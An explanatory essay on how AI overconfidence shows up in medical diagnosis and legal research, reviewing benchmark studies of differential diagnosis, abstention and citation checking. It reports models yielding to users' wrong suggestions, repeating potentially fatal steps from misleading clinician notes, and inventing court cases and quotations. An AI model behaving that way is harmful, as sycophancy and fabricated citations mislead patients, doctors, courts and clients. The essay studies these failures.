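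If the checking program is sound, any formal statement whose proof it accepts follows from the axioms and definitions, but the statement may not mean what its author intended. Suppose an agent has to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number. The statement is then trivial to prove, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number, and the checker will accept the proof. A person still has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

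A program cannot prove most legal and clinical judgements correct, because people disagree about the premises or do not know them. If a buyer has four years from purchase to sue over a defective boiler, a program can use the purchase date to prove when that time ends. If the limit instead runs from when a reasonable buyer would have noticed the defect, someone must decide what "reasonable" means and which witness to believe. In medicine, a program can check a dose against a patient's weight, but the same symptoms can come from several diseases, and no set of axioms determines which one the patient has. A biopsy or a court ruling may settle the question later, sometimes after the doctor has started treatment or the client's time to sue has run out.

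## What does overconfidence do in medical diagnosis?

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A doctor starts with several, orders tests to tell them apart and crosses conditions off as the results come in. Suppose a man arrives with a sudden, severe headache, and the doctor puts migraine at 90%, bleeding around the brain at 5% and everything else at 5%. Migraine is the best single answer, but the doctor still orders a scan because a missed bleed can kill the man and an unnecessary scan does little harm by comparison.

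An AI system that reports only "migraine" can therefore be accurate and still put the man in danger, because doctors don't test for a condition that isn't on their list of possible diagnoses. This premature closure is most dangerous early in a case, when the doctor knows least and should be considering the most conditions.

### The final diagnosis and the differential

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models ranged from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. The model worked through each case in stages, with more information provided as it went. It listed possible diagnoses, chose tests, named a final diagnosis and planned the treatment.

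Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the press release from the hospital group behind the study, reports that every model named the right disease more than 90% of the time when given all the facts. But failure rates often exceeded 80% on the differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms.

The second figure depends heavily on the scoring. A model passed a question only if it included every correct condition and no incorrect one. Suppose a question covers ten conditions and a model correctly decides whether to include each one 85% of the time. Its chance of getting all ten right is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so it fails about 80% of such questions. A final diagnosis is usually one choice, so the same rule lowers a model's score much less there.

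Rao and colleagues' own summary score suggests that the differentials were better than the failure rate implies. The score plots a model's accuracy in five types of question on a radar chart and divides the area of the shape by the area for a perfect model. With five evenly spaced axes, that is the average product of neighbouring accuracies:

Score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

According to the press release, every model failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. A model with 20% accuracy on those questions and 100% on everything else would score (3 + 2 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.68, but Grok 4 scored 0.78, which requires at least 45% accuracy on the differential. Either the press release is wrong about Grok 4, or the score gives credit for partly correct lists of diagnoses. Partial credit seems likelier, because in the paper's statistical model accuracy was only about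 21 points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses.

A gap of 21 points is still a weakness. Rao and colleagues also conclude that models settle on one answer too soon, while doctors remain uncertain. A failed question can't establish this, because the model's list may have been too long rather than too short. The models were tested with optional reasoning settings off, and no doctors took the test, so their pass rate under the same rule is unknown.

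Other graders reached the opposite result. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward records for patients with acute poisoning and had raters score each part of the record. The raters gave DeepSeek's differential diagnoses near-perfect scores (4.98 on average), but the physicians did better on the current diagnosis. GPT-5.1 tended to include the correct diagnosis in its list but not rank it first.

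### How far one new fact should move a diagnosis

Medical schools have long used script concordance tests to assess reasoning under uncertainty. Each question gives a short case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and one new fact. Test-takers rate how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the value of the treatment, usually on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). A panel of experts answers the same questions. The panel's most popular answer usually earns one point, and every other answer earns a fraction of a point that depends on how many experts chose it.

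Suppose the hypothesis is a blood clot in the lung, and the new fact is that the patient took a long flight last week. Of ten experts, six choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2. An answer of +1 earns a full point, 0 earns half a point, and +2 earns a sixth of a point. A person who treats every clue as decisive will score badly, even if the clues usually point in the right direction.

McCoy and colleagues turned this into a test for language models, with 750 questions from ten sets of medical examinations. They compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained doctors), according to *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, PcMed Project's summary of the version published in NEJM AI in 2025.

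| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

Reasoning models matched or beat the students on several of the examinations but did not match senior residents or attending physicians. The models chose extreme ratings too often and frequently failed to recognise when a new fact should not change their assessment.

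Bayes' rule shows how this leads to a premature diagnosis. If a condition starts at 20% and a new fact is 1.5 times as likely in patients who have it as in those who don't, the probability should rise to 27%. A system that treats the fact as ten times as likely will raise the probability to 71%. It may then stop looking, without having made any arithmetic error. The models in the DERELAB test had the opposite problem. They identified a fact as defeating their conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway.

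PcMed Project suggests that training a model to reason step by step might make it less flexible. The scores give mixed support. The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, but o3, which is one, scored highest. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, which tested only four models, GPT-4o beat the reasoning model o1-preview by about 5 points. Both versions also score models against expert opinion rather than the truth about a patient. A model that shifts its judgment further than the panel does is overconfident only if the panel has judged the fact correctly.

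### Answering before the evidence is in

In a script concordance test, the system receives one fact and must make a judgement, but in a real case the facts keep coming and the system can decide when it has seen enough. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) split 1,035 cases into pieces and gave them to 11 models one piece at a time. The models gave more than 55% of their answers within the first two turns. Striking information, such as a laboratory result, prompted early answers even when the models had been told to wait.

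Waiting would often have helped the models. When they revised an answer, they went from wrong to right up to 10.6 times as often as from right to wrong. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) used cases with ten candidate diagnoses and a marked point at which the evidence becomes sufficient to pick the right one. When a model answered before that point, the researchers showed it the evidence it had missed. The models then corrected between 49% and 78% of their wrong early answers, depending on the model.

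So for nearly every model, at least half of the premature errors came from stopping too soon. The rest remained wrong even with sufficient evidence, so forcing the model to wait would not fix them. Waiting can also harm a patient. A doctor who suspects a severe infection rightly starts antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the bacterium. But she keeps reading the results, because she can start treatment without ruling out other diagnoses.

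A still harder test requires the model to collect the facts itself. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) uses such a test, based on the oral examinations that medical students take. The model gets a brief opening description, questions a simulated patient and asks for examination findings. It gives a provisional diagnosis and states its confidence, orders medical tests, and then gives a final diagnosis. For comparison, each model also diagnoses the cases with all the information supplied at once.

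| Model | Provisional diagnosis right | Final diagnosis right | Right with all facts supplied | Average confidence, provisional → final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 35% | 69% | 45% → 77% |
| o4-mini | 15% | 32% | 63% | 38% → 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 23% | 61% | 33% → 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8% | 23% | 52% | 49% → 70% |
| Qwen 3 | 10% | 21% | 47% | 29% → 47% |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta | 10% | 16% | 60% | 30% → 36% |

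The accuracy columns are strict because they count only exact matches for the first diagnosis on the model's list. Chiu and colleagues also judged Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini to be well calibrated overall. Even so, all six models did far worse when they had to find the facts than when they received them.

All six models also tended to raise their confidence in any diagnosis they kept between the two stages, whether it was right or wrong, although Grok 3 Mini's average change was zero. Some rise is reasonable when a diagnosis survives tests that could have refuted it, but the rise had little to do with whether the model's accuracy improved. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar rise when they merely showed Gemma its own earlier answer.

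An automated classifier attributed 47% of 738 of the failures to poor hypotheses, 39% to premature closure and 12% to inadequate tests. The test has flaws that probably lowered the scores. The cases come from published reports, which doctors tend to write about unusual patients. When a model ordered a sensible scan that the report didn't mention, the simulation replied that the scan was not available. Chiu and colleagues also ran each model only once.

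### When the right answer is missing

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in each of 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted choosing that option as an abstention. The table shows four of their five models.

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Confidence, original questions | Abstained when the right option was gone | Chose a wrong option with high confidence |
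| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | 76% |

GPT-5 was the best calibrated of these models on the original questions but the least likely to abstain on the altered ones. Its average confidence still fell from 81% to 69%, and most of its wrong choices came with confidence below 80%, the researchers' threshold for high confidence. A doctor would get some warning only if shown the confidence figure along with the chosen option. The model's confidence was a usable signal, but the model acted on it poorly, which is the distinction Hu and colleagues drew between confidence and the decision to answer.

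The experiment makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Removing the correct diagnosis from the options didn't change the facts about the patient. A model that worked out the diagnosis but couldn't find it on the list had no accurate choice left, because the information was still sufficient. Including "None of these" as an option would have made the test fairer.

A second part of the study has a similar problem. The researchers added warnings to the otherwise unchanged questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Even the strongest warning lowered GPT-5's average confidence by only about 1 point. But no details were missing, so a model that read the case carefully had little reason to become less sure. It would be better to delete a decisive finding, such as the troponin result in a patient with chest pain, and check whether confidence fell.

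### Giving way to suggestions

AI systems that hold on to their own diagnoses can also be quick to adopt someone else's. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) split medical multiple-choice questions into conversations. The model first chose between the correct answer and one wrong answer. If it chose correctly, the user suggested another wrong answer in each new turn, and the model had to stick with its choice or switch. In a second version, the correct answer never appeared, and the model had to keep saying "none of the above" to be correct.

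Each suggestion gives a model another chance to go wrong. If it resists each one 90% of the time, it resists three in a row only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the 17 models' average accuracy was 16 points lower in conversation than when they saw all the options at once. When the right response was to reject every option, they did so 32 points less often on average.

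Newer models were also affected. On difficult cases from the JAMA family of journals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, but its abstention fell by 29.5 points. It tended to keep a diagnosis it had made, but it often abandoned a correct refusal to make one. When some models switched from abstaining to a suggested answer, they adopted wrong suggestions about as often as right ones. A worried patient who asks a chatbot about one disease after another ("could it be lupus?") unintentionally creates this kind of conversation.

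A doctor's suggestion is usually better informed, so a system should give it some weight. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight models give it, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models at various reasoning settings, for a total of 21 variants. Each variant diagnosed the case alone, then with notes from an expert whose list of diagnoses included the right one, and then with notes from a simulated inexperienced doctor whose list omitted it. The researchers instructed the models to do their own analysis.

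The expert's notes raised the share of lists with the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Part of that gain is copying, because the notes contained the answer. The misleading notes lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect varied widely by model. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, GPT-5 lost about 10 with no reasoning and 2 to 4 with more reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro lost essentially nothing. More reasoning reduced the loss in the GPT-5 and Qwen3 families, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost a few points at every reasoning setting.

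The misleading notes also recommended next steps that could hurt the patient. Independent clinicians had rated the harm each step might cause, from mild to death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs per case, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their high settings. Models often repeated a step in only some of their runs. When Lopez and colleagues counted only the steps that a model repeated in more than half of its runs, the average for potentially fatal steps fell from 32% to 5%. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also recovered much of the lost accuracy in the three models they tested this way.

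An AI system that copies a doctor's diagnosis can make her overconfident, even if the copying does no other harm, because she may mistake it for a second opinion. Suppose she is 60% sure of a diagnosis. If the system judges independently and agrees with 80% of right diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4 and should raise her confidence to 86%. If it has read her notes and now agrees with 95% of right diagnoses and 70% of wrong ones, the ratio is about 1.4, and her confidence should rise only to 67%. She sees the same "yes" in both cases, and if she treats the second as independent, she will be overconfident by 19 points. She could avoid this by asking for the system's list of possible diagnoses before she shares her own.

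These results fit with the premature closure in the earlier tests. In Chiu and colleagues' examination, the model often failed to produce the rival diagnosis unprompted. In the conversations, it gave too much weight to a rival diagnosis that the user suggested. In both settings, the diagnosis depended too little on the patient's findings.

### Models that outperform doctors

Doctors also settle on a diagnosis too early, misjudge probabilities and miss diseases. A model's error rate means little without the rate for doctors given the same information. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for OpenAI's o1 models, which date from late 2024.

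Their strongest experiment used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. At three stages, o1 and two attending physicians each wrote a differential from the text available at that time. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them, and almost never guessed. A list succeeded if it included the exact diagnosis or something very close. The published percentages convert into these numbers of missed diagnoses:

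| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival (triage) | 25 of 76 | 34 of 76 | 38 of 76 |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 21 of 76 | 29 of 76 | 36 of 76 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 14 of 76 | 16 of 76 | 23 of 76 |

At triage, the model missed a third of the diagnoses, while the two doctors missed about half. The model's lead was largest when the least information was available, the situation in which Rao and colleagues found models weakest. By admission, the model had correctly diagnosed only two more patients than the better doctor.

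Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1-preview, an early version of the model, five kinds of written case. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its list of diagnoses included the correct one 78% of the time, and the first on the list was correct 52% of the time. It chose the right next test in 87.5% of the cases where the researchers could score one. In the study's most quoted result, it had a median score of 89% on five cases about how to manage a patient, against 34% for doctors using ordinary resources.

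The comparison behind the 55-point gap is also one of the weaker ones. allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique that *Science* published as an online letter, points out that five of the six experiments took the doctors' scores from earlier publications. Different graders had marked those doctors, at a different time. The cases were the same, according to the methods in the study's preprint (*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024)), so the comparison still has some value. But if the new graders were more generous than the old ones, some of the gap comes from the grading. The emergency experiment doesn't have this flaw, since the same graders marked the model and the doctors.

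The letter also objects that the scoring favored long answers, so busy doctors, who write shorter ones, lose points. One management question offered 19 points across 22 items and had no deduction for needless tests, so a model could collect most of the points by listing everything. In the diagnostic cases, a list of any length earned full marks if it included the right disease. For a patient with Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the graders still rated the plan helpful.

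The model's advantage was smaller where length mattered less. On six unpublished diagnostic cases, it scored 97% and doctors scored 74%, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. The most important measure for the man with the headache is the share of diagnoses a doctor must not miss that appear on the list. At triage in a set of teaching cases, the model's lists included a median of 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly better than the doctors' lists.

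### How both sets of results can hold

Both studies tested OpenAI's o1, so a difference between models can't fully explain why their results differ. Much of the difference comes from the grading. Brodeur and colleagues' graders would give full marks to a list with the correct diagnosis, three reasonable alternatives and one that doesn't belong, but Rao and colleagues' graders would fail it. They would also fail a list of five correct conditions out of six, however minor the sixth.

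The two approaches suit different uses. A doctor checking whether she has overlooked something needs a list that includes the right disease, and she can easily discard the extra items. A system that orders the tests itself needs a list that is complete but not padded, because every wrong item leads to a scan or a biopsy.

Neither study measured whether the model stops gathering information at the right point. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, the model interpreted records it was given. It did not have to choose the next question for the patient or decide whether to wait for blood results before answering. A test that provides all the available information and requires only a list of diagnoses cannot detect premature closure. A system could well beat doctors at interpreting a record and still do badly at gathering the information that goes into it.

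Other comparisons between AI and doctors have had mixed results. NEJM Clinician reports that Google's medical system AMIE listed the correct diagnosis more often than unassisted doctors in more than 300 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, even though AMIE received only the patient's history and the doctors also received the test results. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* used an examination in prenatal diagnosis. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had perfect scores on questions that required matching facts, but on questions built around a patient's case, the best model was up to 25 points behind a chief physician. That comparison is with one senior specialist in the field, a much higher standard than the average doctor a patient is likely to see.

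None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Brodeur and colleagues expected newer models to do at least as well as o1 on their tasks, and rising scores on medical questions support that expectation. Models have improved less consistently at holding back an answer. GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o when the correct answer was missing from the options, and GPT-5.2 kept its diagnoses under pressure but not its refusals. A hospital therefore can't assume that a more accurate new model is also better at withholding a diagnosis when it should.

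### From wrong answers to harmed patients

The patients in all of these experiments were fictional or already treated, so the wrong answers harmed nobody. A wrong answer harms a patient only if the doctor or the patient accepts it, it leads to a wrong action or a delay, and nobody notices the error in time. Suppose a system is wrong in 30% of cases, the doctor follows half of the wrong answers, later tests expose half of those in time, and a fifth of the remainder cause lasting harm. Then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.5% of patients suffer lasting harm. The tests of diagnostic accuracy measure only the first of these factors. Doctors working without the system also harm some patients, so a fair evaluation would compare the two rates.

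When a patient consults a system directly, no doctor checks its advice. A 2026 evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, by Ramaswamy and colleagues reported under-triage in 52% of emergencies, meaning the service advised less urgent care than the case required. This is a serious result for a product people use at home, but it measures bad advice, not injury. The effect on patients depends on what they would have done without the product. If 60% would have stayed at home, advice that sends 48% to hospital may leave them slightly better off, but if most would have gone, it could keep them from care they needed. The effect also depends on whether people follow the advice, and Lopez and colleagues cite evidence that language models may fail to help the public identify a condition or choose where to seek care, even when the models do well alone.

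A better average can also hide new errors. Across 70 of the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, the newer o1-preview answered 17 better than GPT-4 and 5 worse. The same can happen when a model replaces a doctor's judgement. In Science Media Centre Spain's *An advanced AI model outperforms medical diagnosis* (2026), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects that Brodeur and colleagues didn't analyse which emergency patients the model got wrong. Its errors might cluster among elderly people, people who don't speak English or people with unusual symptoms.

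The value of a second opinion depends on that overlap. At triage, o1 missed 25 diagnoses and the better doctor missed 34. If the doctor also missed all 25 that the model missed, the model's list would have included the right diagnosis for 9 patients the doctor got wrong, and the doctor would never have been right where the model was wrong. If the two sets of misses didn't overlap at all, at least one of them would have been right for each of the 76 patients. But they would have disagreed in 59 cases, and the doctor would have had to work out which diagnosis was right in each.

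## What does overconfidence do in legal analysis?

In the United States, England and other common-law countries, court decisions are part of the law, and a lower court generally has to follow the rulings of the courts above it. Lawyers therefore support each step of an argument with citations such as *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338. The citation names the parties and refers to page 1338 in volume 15 of the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which prints American federal appeals court decisions. A judge who doubts the argument can read the decision there.

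A legal citation is sound if the case exists, any quoted words appear in it, it supports the lawyer's point, and no later decision or statute has overturned it. Suppose 99% of an AI system's citations refer to real cases, 97% of those quote accurately, 90% of those support the point, and 97% of those are still good law. Then 84% of the citations are sound (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.97), and the other 16% look the same. Lawyers have a signal, "cf.", for a case that supports a point only by analogy, but none for a case that may not exist. A draft with 20 citations would therefore present all of them with full confidence, even though about three would be unsound.

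### Four kinds of error

The table lists the errors from easiest to hardest to see. All the examples except *Casey* come from real filings that *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) used to classify citation errors.

| Error | Example | What exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented case | A litigant in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist | Looking up the case |
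| False quotation | A plaintiff in Colorado quoted a sentence about courts' power to "police themselves" that is not in *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision | Searching the text of the decision |
| Real case that doesn't support the point | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about identifying the exact defamatory words, which the decision doesn't discuss | Reading the decision |
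| Overruled case | A brief relies on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022 | Checking the later decisions |

The simplest citation checker looks up a reference such as 15 F.3d 1338 in a database and compares the names of the parties. It rejects "Graham v. Nyquist" because there is no such case, but accepts *Blackwell v. Eskin* because the case is real and the reference is correct. To catch the error in how the brief uses *Blackwell*, a checker has to separate what the court decided from the losing side's arguments and the court's passing remarks, then compare the decision with the sentence in the brief. This takes interpretation, and a language model doing the check can make the same mistake as the model that wrote the brief.

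A lawyer who sees every citation pass a simple lookup may therefore become too confident in the brief. In the example above, discarding every invented case would raise the share of sound citations only from 84% to 85%.

### What an AI checker catches

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI systems can find errors in legal text. They planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in common use. They also included 300 short statements of what a court had decided, which models had generated for an earlier study. The best checker was GPT-5 working as an agent, with access to the web and to CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. It found 82.8% of the errors, compared with 63.1% when it judged the excerpts without searching.

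GPT-5 found 84.0% of the misrepresented decisions and 82.6% of the altered quotations, but only 18.2% of the wrong page numbers. The official page numbers come from commercial publishers and free databases lack them, so a more capable model would not solve this problem.

The 84.0% probably overstates performance, because 258 of the 300 model-generated statements were wrong and a checker that rejected every one would have been right 86% of the time. Only 47.6% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error, so for every 100 errors it would find about 83 and wrongly flag about 90 other passages. In ordinary briefs with fewer errors, an even larger share of its warnings would be false. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better on both counts.

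Some of the false alarms came from overconfidence in a failed search. The test included 129 genuine citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, flagged 65.9% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 24.0%. Suppose 5% of citations are invented, and a database lacks all of those and 10% of the genuine ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a missing case is invented is

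0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 34%

A failed search is a good reason to look elsewhere, but not enough to accuse a lawyer of citing a fake. GPT-5 often did look elsewhere. But in some runs it searched an opinion again after finding what it needed, and wrongly became less sure of a citation it had already confirmed.

### How often models invent cases

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations against CourtListener and Westlaw, a subscription database. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the cited name and reference belonged to different cases.

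| Model | Hallucinated citations | Chance of at least one in 20 citations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o, best mid-2024 version | 1.23% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 6.57% | 74% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. But they may cluster in some documents, which would leave more documents with no errors.

The increase after GPT-4o is surprising, since the newer models have more knowledge. One possible reason is that they cite less famous cases. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmarks that other decisions had cited more than 500 times, while the median case cited by one version of GPT-4o had been cited 105 times. Kalai and colleagues' proof implies that a model is most likely to invent details when the relevant facts were rare in its training text. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so a reviewer has more to check. The results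 cover only one company's models and stop at GPT-5.1, so they don't show whether the models of late 2026 invent fewer cases.

### What the courts have counted

The legal scholar Damien Charlotin maintains the best-known record of such errors, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on content invented by AI, usually fake citations. With a few exceptions, he leaves out unproven allegations. The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the website Vaquill. That is an increase of about five a day, although some of the new entries may be older decisions he found later.

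Charlotin's database covers lawyers and people who represent themselves, in countries including Australia, Brazil and the United Kingdom. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in late October, but its total includes suspected cases, so it isn't directly comparable with Charlotin's.

None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Suppose courts find fake citations in 10 of 10,000 AI-assisted filings in one year and in 300 of a million two years later. The count would have risen 30-fold while the risk per filing fell from 0.1% to 0.03%. If the number of AI-assisted filings had only doubled, the same counts would mean the risk had risen 15-fold. Judges have also become more alert to fake citations, which raises the count even if lawyers make no more errors.

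The counts cover only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, so they overrepresent those that are easiest to prove. A judge can establish in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but may never read a real one closely enough to see that it doesn't support the point it's cited for. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, records seven misrepresented cases as well as ten fabricated ones, which suggests how much closer reading can uncover. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers at first defended them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

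Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University found in 2025 that most of the American lawyers in these cases worked alone or in small firms. Liu and colleagues report that the share of cases from people without a lawyer has risen every year. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the filers had most often used chatbots rather than specialised legal software. Many people without a lawyer, and some small firms, can't afford the subscription databases that would expose an invented case. The lawyers in *Mata* had turned to ChatGPT partly because their own subscription covered too little federal law. But these findings don't prove that small firms are more careless with AI, because nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings they produce.

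### Research tools that retrieve documents

Legal publishers sell AI research tools that search a database before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* explains it in two steps. The software converts the lawyer's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds documents with similar numbers. It then gives those documents to a language model, which uses them to write an answer.

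Retrieval reduces invented citations because the model can copy case names and citations from the retrieved documents instead of relying on memory. It does less to prevent misreading. The search may return a decision that uses the same words about a different issue or comes from a court in another state. Even with the right decision, the model may mistake a dissenting judge's view for the court's. Because the answer then links to a real case, the error can be more convincing than an invented citation.

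Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucination-Free?* that three leading AI legal research tools, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if the source it cited did not support it, so these rates are not limited to invented cases.

The tests date from 2024, and the publishers have since changed their products, so the percentages are out of date. The problem persists, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), which gives *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals court decision, as an example.

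### Legal agents

Newer tests give an agent a whole assignment. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. Each task contains an instruction and a client's documents, and the agent has to produce a piece of work for a lawyer to review (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, 2026). LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task in which a company is buying a software business for $458 million. The agent has to read eight important contracts and other documents, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risks and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. To complete the task, it must meet all 57 marking criteria, which cover nine legal issues hidden in the documents.

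Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, publishes results for current systems on this benchmark:

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% |

The two columns differ so much because small error rates add up over a long list. If an agent met each of 57 criteria 96.3% of the time, independently, it would meet all of them in 0.963⁵⁷ = 12% of tasks. Gemini 4 Argon does better, probably because some tasks have fewer criteria and because its failures are concentrated in some tasks. Such clustering may also explain why Muse Ember completes more tasks than Qwen 4 Max while meeting slightly fewer criteria. Clustered errors are better for a law firm because they leave more documents free of errors.

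All-or-nothing marking can make a good system look bad, as it did in Rao and colleagues' tests of medical diagnosis. A memo that covers 56 of 57 points is valuable if a lawyer is going to review it. But if the missing point is a clause that lets the target's largest customer cancel its contract, the buyer may greatly overpay. The scores don't show how serious each failure was, or whether the agent flagged the parts it was unsure of. An agent that marked the right two pages of a memo as doubtful would save its reviewer a lot of time, but would score the same as one that was equally confident throughout.

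Artificial Analysis runs an independent version with 120 private tasks from Harvey's team. Its main measure is also the share of tasks on which a model meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis revised the test after publishing its first scores, so those scores are not comparable with the current ones.

### When the law or the facts change

A legal conclusion can become wrong even if the original research was sound. A court may overrule a precedent during the case, the other side may cite a decision that the lawyer missed, or a new document may change the facts.

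Overruling is difficult for a tool that searches for similar text. In one of Magesh and colleagues' examples, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Casey* as the test that a restriction on abortion must pass under the US Constitution, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. Courts had applied the old test for thirty years, so a search is likely to return many decisions that use it. *Dobbs* outweighs all of them, and a system that treated each one as further support would become more confident in the wrong answer.

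Subscription databases attach warnings to cases that later courts have overruled or criticised. Liu and colleagues point out that CourtListener has no information on whether a precedent is still good law. An agent that relies on CourtListener can confirm that a case exists and contains the quoted words, but it has to find any later overruling itself. Liu and colleagues' benchmark doesn't include overruled cases, and there appears to be no published measurement of how often models notice an overruling.

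The closest evidence comes from the DERELAB test, in which GPT-5-mini usually recognised that a new fact weakened its conclusion but seldom revised it. The test's rules had exceptions, as many legal rules do, but used invented words, so the test can't show how often this happens with real precedents.

Adverse authority, meaning a decision that goes against the client, raises a different problem. A lawyer who asks for cases in which the time limit ran from the discovery of a defect will mostly get cases that help the client. Like the triples that language models proposed in the *Failing to Falsify* experiment, such a search is unlikely to prove the searcher wrong. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a contrary ruling exists, and the search would find it half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance should fall to

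(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 25%

A system that reports "there is no contrary authority" after such a search is overconfident. American lawyers must tell the court about directly contrary rulings that bind it, even if the other side has missed them, so this error can damage the lawyer's standing as well as the client's case.

A change in the facts can affect advice the client has already received. Suppose a client has a claim worth $100,000, an AI system puts the chance of winning at 80%, and the other side offers $40,000 to settle. A newly found email then shows that the client knew about the defect two years earlier than anyone thought. The claim is now probably too late, and the true chance of winning falls to 20%. If the system stays at 80%, the client will turn down $40,000 because the claim seems to be worth $80,000 on average, when it is worth $20,000 before legal costs. The system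 also has to revise every part of its memo that depended on the old date. If it corrects only the timeline, the settlement advice will still be wrong. Harvey's benchmark supplies the client's documents at the start of a task, so it tests whether an agent can find an issue in a file but not whether it can revise its conclusions when new facts arrive.

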